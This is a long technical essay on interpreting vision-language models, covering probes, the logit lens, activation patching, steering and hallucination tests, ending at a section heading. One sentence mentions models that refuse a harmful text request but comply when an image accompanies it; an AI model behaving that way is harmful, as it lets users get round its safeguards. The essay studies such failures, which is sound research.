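# Mechanistic interpretability of multimodal models for trustworthiness and test-time intervention

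## How an image reaches a model's answer, and what can be changed on the way

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. It converts a picture into vectors, processes them alongside the text of a question, and produces an answer one word at a time. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about camera footage. The answers are fluent but sometimes contradict the picture. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, is one way to find out why. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for the field: people understand how a network reaches its decisions if they can use their knowledge of the mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

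Suppose a model is given a picture of a blue banana, is asked its colour, and answers "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tests ten open-weight models on cases like this. Two faults could produce the wrong answer. The part of the model that processes the picture may have failed to register the blue, or the model's internal vectors may encode the blue but an association between bananas and yellow, learned from text, overrides it. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened.

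Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) argue in *Encoded but Unused* that missing evidence calls for a better vision component, while unused evidence calls for a better way of getting it to the answer. In questions about an object's colour, material or shape, they tried to correct both kinds of error by raising the model's attention to the part of the picture that held the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors) had found the right evidence, and 12% of the errors in which it had found none. The repair therefore worked about twice as often where the probe had found evidence, but the probe was far from separating the two kinds of error cleanly. Extra attention should do little where the evidence is absent, so the 12% suggests that the probe misses some of it, and the repair failed to correct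 about three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence.

### From pixels to the first word

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. Qwen3-VL, a widely studied open-weight family, has this design (Qwen, 2025), as do the older LLaVA models.

The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. In Google's Gemma 3, an 896×896 picture and 14-pixel patches make a 64×64 grid, or 4,096 patches (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes in information from other patches, so the vector for a piece of banana skin may also carry something about the bowl beside it. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, each covering a square 56 pixels wide.

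Next, the connecting network, which most papers call the projector, maps these vectors to the width that the language model expects, producing the image tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, these enter the language model's context like the embedding (the input vector) of any other token. The number of image tokens varies widely between models. Qwen3-VL accepts pictures at their own resolution and merges each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one image token. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on multimodal retrieval, lists 16-pixel patches for the 2B version. At that patch size, an 896×896 picture would produce 784 image tokens, about three times as many as in Gemma 3.

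The image tokens usually come first in the sequence, followed by the query tokens, which hold the question. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token.

This sequence passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-VL-2B. After every layer the model holds one vector for each position, its hidden state. *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) writes out the standard update of a hidden state $x$ within one layer, which in slightly simplified notation is

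$$u = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x' = u + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(u)).$$

Norm rescales the vector. FFN, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately, so positions exchange information only through attention. Attention and FFN both add to the existing state instead of overwriting it, which is why a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 can still influence layer 20.

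Attention runs in several parallel units, the attention heads. Qwen2-VL-2B has 12 in each of its 28 layers, 336 altogether. A head compares position $i$ with each position $j$, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mixture of information into position $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

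Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are short vectors that the head computes from the hidden states, and $d$ is the dimension of $q$ and $k$. The causal mask $M$ is zero when $j$ is at or before $i$ in the sequence and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, which forces the weight on every later position to zero.

Because the picture precedes the question, the mask prevents the image tokens from taking in anything from the question. Veikherman and colleagues rely on this when they treat whatever they find in those tokens as information from the image alone. If the text before the picture stays the same, the image tokens go through exactly the same hidden states whether the user asks about the banana's colour or its ripeness. The model must therefore select the relevant information at later tokens. Visual information can go straight from the image tokens to the last token or pass through the query tokens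 first, and Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found models using both pathways.

The output layer uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "yellow" scores higher than "blue" and every other entry, a model that always picks the most likely word answers "yellow". The model adds the chosen word to the sequence and repeats the process, so later words in a long caption depend on the model's earlier words as well as the picture.

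Researchers use activation patching to learn which hidden states an answer depends on. They copy hidden states from one run, such as one with an image of a yellow banana, into a run with a blue banana, and check whether the answer changes to match the first image.

### Designs that depart from the plan

Some recent models receive image features at the input and again at later points in the language model. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate depths of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, a technique adapted from an earlier model called DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry points determine the answer by recolouring an object from red to blue at some of them and leaving it red at the others. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers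 about the object changed when only the later entry points carried the new colour, compared with 5% when only the input did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, changing only the input changed 65–74% of the answers, while changing only the later entry points changed none. Editing the image tokens only at the input of the original DeepStack model would therefore miss most of the evidence that determines its answer to a colour question, and this can't be seen from the architecture diagram.

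In models with cross-attention, the part that generates the answer gets image information from a separate sequence. T5Gemma 2, for instance, places the image tokens in an encoder without a causal mask, and its decoder attends to the encoder's final states. Image tokens in such an encoder can take in information from the question, so the argument based on the causal mask doesn't hold for them.

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3, two models that learn from the start to generate images as well as text, visual information reaches the text mainly through a single token that marks the end of the image. Cutting off attention to this token damaged captions more than cutting off attention to all the image tokens. In LLaVA-type models, by contrast, the same information travels through many image tokens.

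Not every model uses standard attention heads in every layer. In Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of the 24 layers use linear attention, which folds earlier positions into a running summary, and only the other six compute the full table of weights described above. A method that raises or blocks individual weights can therefore be applied in far fewer places in such a model.

### Naming and counting the errors

Grounding means basing an answer on what the image shows. It usually competes with the language prior, the answer the model would give from text statistics alone. The prior is often useful, and sometimes it is what the user wants. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs a picture of a blue strawberry with two prompts, one directing the model to the picture and the other to its prior knowledge. The correct answer to the second prompt is "red". In the banana example, the model is wrong because it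 answers a question about the picture from its prior.

Object hallucination is narrower: the model states that an object is present when the image does not contain it. Two tests dominate its measurement. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which checks the objects in a free caption against human annotations of the image and yields two numbers:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

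A caption that names five objects, one of them absent, scores 20% on the per-object version. Papers now often treat the whole caption as the unit for the second number. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does this and asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, which has many chances to contain at least one mistake. A model can also improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

POPE asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of scoring captions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed it after finding that caption scoring was sensitive to the instruction and favoured short captions. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, by how common they are in the dataset, and by how often they appear with objects that are in the image. The last, "adversarial" set is the strongest test of whether a model relies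 on its language prior, since a fork is a good guess wherever there is a plate. The full version has 27,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). A model that always answered "yes" would get 50% accuracy and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 67%, so an F1 score in the sixties means little on its own.

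Neither test would detect that a model had called the blue banana yellow. The banana is in the picture, so "yes" is the right answer on POPE, and a caption that mentions a yellow banana doesn't raise the CHAIR score. The tests also don't measure a different failure, in which a model refuses a harmful request given as text alone but complies when an image accompanies it.

### Where a running model can be changed

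A test-time intervention is a change made while a trained model produces an answer, without updating its weights. It can be made at four points along the route described above, and these require very different levels of access to the model.

| Place | Example of a change | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Crop, blur or highlight part of the picture; reword the question | Permission to send requests |
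| Attention | Raise or block the weights between chosen positions | The model's weights, and code that exposes the attention computation |
| Hidden states | Add a steering vector, a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely | The model's weights, and the ability to read and overwrite states at a chosen layer |
| Output probabilities | Lower the score of words that the model would favour without the picture | Scores for the whole vocabulary at each step, and control over the choice of word |

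Changing the input is easy, but the gains can be small. When Veikherman and colleagues blurred everything around the object being asked about, LLaVA's error rate fell from 39.2% to 36.6%. They used human annotations to locate the object, whereas a deployed system would need its own detector. Input changes can also have effects that are not visible in the answers. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the permitted answers in the prompt changed the route by which Qwen3-VL-4B recognised objects but hardly affected its accuracy.

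Changing attention alters how information moves between positions, so it suits a model that has encoded the evidence but fails to pass it on to the answer. The 25.2% correction rate came from this kind of change and depended on the same human annotations. Changing hidden states is a more general method, but it carries a greater risk of unintended changes in behaviour, because one state holds many properties and every later layer builds on it.

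Most methods that work on the output probabilities are forms of contrastive decoding. In a common form, the model runs twice, once with the picture intact and once with it distorted or removed. If "yellow" scores just as well without a usable picture, the score must come from the prior, and subtracting part of the second run's scores from the first's lowers it. The second run requires extra computation. *CWCD* (2026) applies a method of this kind to medical reports, where a stock phrase that ignores the scan could do real harm. Contrastive decoding doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it can only re-rank words using scores the model has already computed, so it can't recover the blue if the encoder didn't pass it on.

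A customer who uses a commercial model through an interface can usually change the input and perhaps see a few of the output probabilities. Only the developer, or someone else who has the weights, can work on attention and hidden states. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, and fairly small ones. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and Salazar and colleagues studied models with 4 to 32 billion. The tasks are mostly short questions with one-word answers.

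### What "trust" can mean

Salazar and colleagues introduce their work by saying that understanding this information flow is critical for interpretability, trustworthiness and test-time interventions. "Trustworthiness" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It can mean fewer wrong answers. The evidence for this is a lower error rate on questions that weren't used to design the intervention, along with a count of the answers that changed from right to wrong.

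Some methods warn the user when an answer is unreliable. The model still makes the same mistakes, but the user learns which answers to check. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) takes this approach. Such methods should be judged by how well their warnings separate bad answers from good ones, and raw accuracy can mislead. One of the paper's test sets asks about three absent objects for every one that is present, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time.

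Or it can mean evidence that an outsider, such as a regulator or a hospital deciding whether to buy, can check. Sharkey and colleagues hope that interpretability will provide more of this assurance, but they concede that the field is still far from meeting most of its goals. Others can at least test a claim about a mechanism. If the claim is that an answer depends on certain hidden states, anyone with the weights can replace those states and see whether the answer changes as predicted. An outsider without the weights has to rely on what the developer reports.

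The claim examined here is that knowing the route from image to answer helps to reduce errors, detect wrong answers and explain the model's behavior. These goals are separate, since a developer could reduce errors by trial and error without being able to explain them, and a detector could flag every wrong answer without correcting any. The claim is a strong one because each goal has a simpler method that ignores the route. An intervention placed by diagnosis has to outperform one placed by trying every layer and keeping the best. A warning based on hidden states has to outperform one based on output probabilities, which take almost no computation to read. An explanation of the mechanism has to predict answers on images that weren't used to discover it, or it gives an outsider nothing beyond what an ordinary accuracy test would.

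## Telling a failure to see from a failure to use what was seen

Researchers have two main tools, probes and the logit lens, for finding out whether a model answered wrongly because it lacked the evidence or because it didn't use it. Both tools read facts from hidden states, but neither can show that the answer depends on those facts, and some of the bolder claims in this literature don't account for this limitation.

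### Reading a fact from hidden states

To build a probe for blueness, a researcher runs labelled images through the frozen model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains a small classifier on them. Logistic regression is the usual choice:

$$P(\text{blue}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The researcher then scores the probe on images held out from training. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen blue example above a randomly chosen example of another colour. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

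A probe can score well for the wrong reason, either because it learned the task from its own training data or because it relies on a cue that accompanies the fact, such as recognising grass and inferring green. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) guards against the first problem by retraining its probes on shuffled labels. If a probe still scores well on shuffled labels, its score is weak evidence about the hidden states. Shuffling doesn't show whether a probe relies on an accompanying cue.

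A poor probe score is harder to interpret. Chandhok and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Probes on LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder were right about 50% of the time, where chance is 25%, and the researchers blamed the encoder for losing the information. Yet the complete 7B model answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the 13B model 74%. A language model without the pictures got 25.6%, so guesswork doesn't explain the difference. LLaVA's language model gets all its information about a picture through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have included how the objects were arranged. The probe probably missed this because the researchers had averaged all of an image's vectors into one, which discards much of the information about where things were. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) also uses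 averaged features, from 14 encoders, but takes near-chance scores to mean only that those probes recovered little information, not necessarily that the information was missing.

Weak visual features do not always cause a failure, either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes experiments that block self-attention in the encoder, the language model or both, in three CLIP-based models. The results suggest that the language model can itself do some of the image interpretation.

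The logit lens needs no training. It takes the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to it, as if the layers in between did not exist:

$$\mathrm{logit}^{(\ell)}(t)=\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)\cdot W[t]$$

$W[t]$ is the output layer's vector for vocabulary entry $t$, and the logit is that entry's score before the softmax. When "blue" outscores "yellow" at layer 20, the model would be more likely to output "blue" than "yellow" if it stopped there. The result can depend heavily on small choices, such as which written forms of an answer to score. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the highest score among six forms of each answer, including capitalised and space-prefixed ones. In BLIP-2, this improved the visual answer's average rank in the vocabulary from 170 to 2.8. The lens can also miss a fact altogether, because training fits the output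 layer to final hidden states and an earlier layer may hold the colour in a form that the output layer can't decode.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether later layers use the information it detects. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained probes on the vision encoders of six models to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The encoders encoded information about the alterations, but the models' preferred answer changed on only 2–11% of the same samples. Some of the unchanged answers may have been reasonable, since not every change to an image is relevant to the question.

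### Ten models and a blue banana

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use pictures in which the right answer does change, taken from Visual CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). It has 493 colour conflicts, such as the blue banana, and 727 size conflicts, in which the usually smaller of two objects is the larger one. The researchers ran seven models of roughly 7–8 billion parameters and three larger ones, and used the logit lens on the last token to follow the visual answer and the prior answer through every layer.

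For each picture they recorded the crossover, the first layer at which the visual answer overtakes the prior and stays ahead. On colour, the average crossover came 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B. They counted a picture as a success if the visual answer still led at the final layer. The success rate was 58% in InternVL2-8B and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision. Those two models cross over at similar depths, 66% and 60%, so an early crossover does not guarantee success. Larger versions succeeded more often in two families, with InternVL2 rising from 58% to 87% at 26B and Qwen2-VL from 75% to 96% at 72B.

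The size results are less reliable. When the researchers changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement fell to 48–54%, which suggests that the models were partly responding to keywords. The paper's main claim therefore depends on the colour results.

The claim is that the models encode the blue equally well whether they go on to say "blue" or "yellow". Two measurements support it. The first is the distance between the hidden states for the altered picture and the ordinary one. The ratio of the distance in successes to the distance in failures was between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models, and in six the difference was not statistically significant. In three of the other four, the distance was larger in failures. The second measurement used probes in the seven smaller models. Their AUC was already above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and at least 0.98 by the middle.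 The probes' average confidence in the visual attribute differed by no more than 0.022 between successes and failures.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that, across the seven models, the success rate correlated with the final-layer gap between the visual and prior scores at $\rho = 0.847$, but with encoding strength, measured by the distance between hidden states, at only 0.198. They conclude that the models perceive the picture well but fail to arbitrate between it and the prior.

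The first correlation is true almost by definition. A picture counts as a success when its final-layer gap is positive, so a model with a larger average gap will nearly always have a higher success rate. The second correlation is weak evidence because with only seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between encoding and success would have gone unnoticed.

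Comparing successes and failures within each model is a better test, but how much it shows depends on what the probes had to recognise. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say the probes classify the visual attribute, but concede that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be more targeted. If the probes only had to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones, they could have done so by detecting traces of the recolouring. The distance measure has the same weakness, since two hidden states can differ for reasons unrelated to "blue".

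### Patching all the tokens, and patching some

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested causality with activation patching on 100 colour pictures in each of nine models. When they replaced the states of all the tokens around the crossover layer with those from a run on the ordinary yellow banana, 60–84% of answers flipped from "blue" to "yellow". They interpreted this as confirmation that the patched layer causally affects the decision.

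The flip rate alone can't confirm that. In models that take in the image only at the input, as all nine do, the layers above $\ell$ compute the first answer word from the hidden states at $\ell$ and nothing else:

$$\text{first-word scores}=G_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If all $n$ states come from the yellow-banana run, the output is whatever that run would have produced, whether the states are patched at layer 2 or layer 30. The flip rate therefore measures how often the model answers "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one, and gives no information about the chosen layer. The researchers also attach significance to the fact that none of the 900 patched samples flipped from the prior to the visual answer, but the copied states always came from an ordinary picture, so such a flip would have required the model to call a yellow banana blue.

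Replacing only some of the states is much more informative, because states from both runs then compete in the remaining layers. The table shows how many answers out of 100 flipped from the visual answer to the prior.

| Model | All tokens replaced | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
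| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

In most of these models, the image tokens still carry nearly all the evidence at the patched layer, but Qwen2-VL-7B is an exception. Replacing its text tokens never flips the answer, but 25 of the 82 flips disappear when the text tokens keep their original states. The colour is probably in both the image and text tokens by that layer, and in some cases the copy in the text tokens is enough to preserve the answer. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that visual information can travel through the query tokens.

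At the crossover, the logit lens shows "blue" ahead at the last token, but replacing only that token's state with its yellow-banana state flipped 0–1% of answers, presumably because later layers read the colour again from the other tokens. The crossover therefore marks a change in the lens's output at that position, not the point at which the model's answer is fixed.

The patching experiment also mostly started with pictures that the model had answered correctly and made those answers wrong. This shows that correct answers depend on the image tokens, but the claim is about pictures that the model got wrong before any patching.

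The steering experiments do address those errors. In three models, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures and added it to every token. They also tried using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features, to strengthen visual features and weaken those tied to prior knowledge. The largest gain on 293 held-out colour pictures was 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2-8B, where steering corrected 14 of about 48 errors and made 3 correct answers wrong. The researchers report the best of five layers for each model and don't say they chose it on separate data, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. They also don't explain why InternVL2's starting accuracy is 83.6% here, when the visual answer led on only 58% of pictures in the earlier analysis.

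Steering, which added the average difference that an altered picture makes, worked best at layer 3 of InternVL2. At layers 19 and 26, on either side of the model's average crossover, it gained at most 0.3 points, so an engineer who used the crossover to choose a layer would have chosen the wrong one. The result also fits poorly with the claim that encoding is not the problem, because adding this difference at layer 3 amounts to amplifying the visual evidence early on. If this corrects errors, then in at least some of them the evidence was present but too weak.

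### How many errors leave the evidence unused

Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure this with ordinary photographs. For each attribute question, they applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and checked at each layer whether the right word outranked the alternatives. A small classifier then combined the results across layers to classify the evidence as present or absent. It detected the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

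Because the probe makes mistakes, they also derived a lower bound for the true share $\mu$ of errors in which the model had the evidence. They blurred or partly covered the object and measured how often the probe then failed to find it:

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the original}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the degraded image}\mid\text{error})}$$

If the probe detects evidence in badly degraded images, the denominator shrinks and the bound falls. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's figure corresponds to a probe that detects no evidence in about 69% of the degraded images. The bound assumes that degrading the picture is a conservative stand-in for removing the evidence. It also can't rule out that the probe infers a typical colour from the kind of object, so the blue banana remains a useful complement.

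A stricter test on harder pictures gives lower figures. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the 197 normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 49.8% of the errors where it gave the usual count instead of the true one, a probe on the last token gave the true count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer. The figure for the 7B model was 62.5%. In the remaining errors, the true count may have been missing from the image tokens, or it may never have reached the last token in readable form. These two possibilities can't be distinguished with a probe on the last token.

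Zhou and colleagues then copied the last token's state from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run, one layer at a time. Through the middle layers, this hardly changed the model's preference between the two counts. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 logits. It was 0.301 at the output, where the swap reproduces the edited picture's result, so 0.301 is the whole average effect of the extra leg on the model's preference. The count could be read from the middle layers, but it had very little influence on the answer there.

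*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared full models with their own vision encoders. In one task, the model sees a point marked in one image and has to choose the matching point from four in a second image. The encoder's answer was taken to be the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The DINOv2 encoder was right 81.9% of the time. The full model built on the same frozen encoder was right 17.0% of the time, and 25.1% when given a blank image. The encoder also beat the full model on the other five tasks, which included judging depth and matching art styles. The gap also appeared in widely used models such as InternVL and Qwen-VL.

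They then looked for the point of failure. In the four tasks they traced layer by layer, the image features generally stayed useful through the projector and most of the language model, although in some tasks DINOv2's became much less useful in the last layer. Prompts learned from 1,000 examples barely helped. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped most.

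This is good evidence that the language model is the bottleneck on these tasks, but the failure differs from the one in the banana case. People who knew the task wrote the similarity rule, whereas the full model has to work out from a prompt that it should compare five points and report a letter. It may never have learned to do so. Chandhok and colleagues found something similar with dog breeds: probes identified the breed from LLaVA-1.5's encoder 91.9% of the time and after the projector 88.7% of the time, but the model itself answered correctly only 19.9% of the time. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. A steering vector that weakens the prior would do little for a model that hasn't learned to connect the visual features with the breed's name.

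### When the detail is gone

The encoder, or the resizing that precedes it, does sometimes lose the fact. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, tested this on 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. They measure how many image tokens an object spans on each side:

$$S=\frac{m\,s}{t}$$

Here $m$ is the object's size in pixels in the original image, $s$ is the factor by which the image shrinks before the model receives it, and $t$ is the width of a token in pixels. One architectural drawing was 11,236 pixels wide and contained symbols 74 pixels across. When the whole drawing was sent as one image, each symbol shrank to about 13 pixels, or 40% of a token's width. The object size at which models found half the objects ranged from under 0.3 to 1.28 tokens per side.

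Gemini 3.8 allowed an unusually clean test because callers can change the number of image tokens without changing the pixels. It found 0.44 of 8-pixel objects at the lowest of its three token settings, 0.54 at the middle one and 0.71 at the highest. Splitting large images into overlapping views raised recall by up to 0.28, from 0.62 to 0.90. A crop from the original file can restore detail lost in resizing, but grids, marks or interpolation added afterwards can't. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) also points out that when a user sends a full image to a commercial service, part of it may never reach the model.

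A successful crop doesn't prove that the encoder was at fault, though. Shi and colleagues found that models can also miss objects because one request contains too much to search and report, and cropping reduces the search as well as enlarging the target. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) describes how BLIP-2 read "moma" on a sign as "ama", then got closer to the right answer as the crop tightened. The model had evidently found the sign but couldn't make out the word.

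The projector can lose information too. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measures this by training a network to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the projector's output. A large error shows where fine detail has become hard to recover, but it doesn't show whether the question needed that detail. When Chandhok and colleagues probed for dog breeds, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points at this step.

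### From test result to repair

The easiest first test is to give the model a crop from the original file at a higher effective resolution. If the answer becomes correct, the next test is to hide the background in the full image without enlarging the object. If the model also answers correctly then, the object was already visible and the background clutter caused the error. If only the enlarged crop works, the model wasn't receiving enough detail.

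If neither helps, the next step is to probe for the exact fact at the encoder's output, after the projector and in the language model's layers. The probe needs training images in which the fact contradicts the usual prior, a shuffled-label control, and a separate vector for each part of the image. If the probe finds the fact, the step after that is to intervene on the examples the model gets wrong, for example by raising attention to the object or strengthening the evidence in the image tokens.

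| Result | Most likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only an enlarged crop from the original corrects the answer | Detail lost in resizing or encoding | Crop, split the image, or use more image tokens |
| Hiding the background is enough | Too much to search | Narrow the request or remove distractors |
| Several kinds of probe fail at the encoder, and the model fails however the question is worded | Encoder | Retrain or replace the encoder |
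| The fact is readable before the projector but not after it | Projector | Retrain the projector |
| The fact is readable in the image tokens, and strengthening it corrects the answer | Language model: evidence too weak or overridden | Adjust attention or steer hidden states |
| The fact is readable, but no such change helps, and the model fails on the whole task | Language model: skill not learned | Fine-tune the language model |

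The third row needs the most caution because failed probes are the weakest evidence in the table. Before replacing the encoder, a developer should check that the complete model never correctly answers questions that depend on the information the probes failed to find. LLaVA-1.5 would have failed this check because it answered some questions about left and right correctly.

Someone without the weights can run the first two tests and little else, apart from blurring the picture to see whether the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues did this on RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects. About half the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even the strongest, which made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. Over 90% of those unchanged answers were correct, so a correct answer to such a question is poor evidence that the model used the picture.

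## Tracing the route from image to answer

A probe may show that a model's image tokens contain information about the banana's blue color, but the model predicts its answer from the last token, so that information still has to reach the last token. On the direct pathway, it moves straight there from the image tokens. On the text-mediated pathway, it moves first to the query tokens and then to the last token. Correcting an error requires knowing which pathway the model uses, because strengthening one may do little for information that travels along the other.

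Researchers trace the route from image to answer by blocking a connection to see what the model can no longer do, or by activation patching, which replaces some of the model's activations with those from a different image. Early studies contradicted each other, partly because they relied on blocking alone.

### Blocking a connection

Attention knockout began as a tool for text-only language models. The researcher runs the model normally and records its answer, then chooses a set of reading positions $R$ and a set of source positions $S$, and runs the model again with a changed attention mask:

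$$\hat M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i\in R \text{ and } j\in S\\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$M$ is the ordinary causal mask, and position $i$ reads from position $j$. The change stops every position in $R$ from reading directly from $S$ in that layer. To test the direct pathway, a researcher sets $R$ to the last token and $S$ to all the image tokens. The text-mediated pathway has two steps, and the researcher can block either the query tokens' access to the image or the last token's access to the query.

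Blocking attention to the image makes the remaining weights grow, because they still have to sum to one. Suppose a head at the last token puts 0.1 of its weight on the image, 0.6 on the query and 0.3 elsewhere. With the image blocked, the other two weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The last token loses the visual content and receives more of everything else, and either change could lower accuracy.

A researcher can apply the block in every layer or only in a window of neighbouring layers. A window helps find the depth at which information moves, but the model can still move it in the other layers, so a small effect is weak evidence that the connection is unimportant. Even when a block in every layer has no effect, either the model didn't use the connection or it got the information another way once the connection was gone.

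### Swapping the evidence

Activation patching changes the information passing through a model's connections without blocking any of them. It requires two images for which the same question has different answers. Salazar and colleagues drew simple pairs, using coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. For object recognition, they changed the shape but kept its colour and position. For localization, which asks where in the image the shape is, they moved it. For spatial relations, they put a second shape in the centre and moved the outer one, for example from left of the central shape to above it.

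It is hard to change one fact in a photograph and nothing else. For localization and relations, Salazar and colleagues mirrored the photograph, which turns "left" into "right" and preserves the rest of the scene. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that suit the same question, such as "What is the person holding?" They kept only the pairs in which the model answered correctly for both pictures.

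The experiment then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the donor picture and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the original picture and, at layer $\ell$, overwrite the states of one group of tokens $G$ with the donor's states from the same positions.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure how probable the donor's answer has become.

In symbols, with a tilde for the donor run, the state at position $k$ becomes

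$$h'_k=\begin{cases}\tilde h_k^{(\ell)} & \text{if } k\in G\\ h_k^{(\ell)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The restoration score compares the resulting change in probability with the largest change that one would expect:

$$\text{restoration score}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde y)-P_{\text{original}}(\tilde y)}{P_{\text{donor}}(\tilde y)-P_{\text{original}}(\tilde y)}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the correct answer for the donor picture. Suppose the original picture shows a circle and the donor shows a square. The model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 on the original and 0.92 on the donor. Patching the image tokens raises the probability on the original to 0.74. The score is $(0.74-0.02)/(0.92-0.02)=0.72/0.90=0.80$, so the patched states account for 80% of the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 would mean patching had no effect on the probability of "square".

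Repeating the patch at each layer shows which tokens carry the information there. On the text-mediated pathway, patching the image tokens changes the answer in early layers but not in later ones, after the relevant information has moved to the query tokens. Patching the query tokens changes the answer in the middle layers, and patching the last token changes it near the end. On the direct pathway, patching the query tokens has no effect at any layer.

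Patching the query tokens at one layer can miss an effect, because they can attend to the original image again in the next layer and undo the change. Salazar and colleagues also patched the query tokens in all layers at once, which prevents this. The query tokens then carry information from the donor image throughout, while the image tokens carry information from the original, so the answer shows which set of tokens it depends on.

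### Three studies that disagreed

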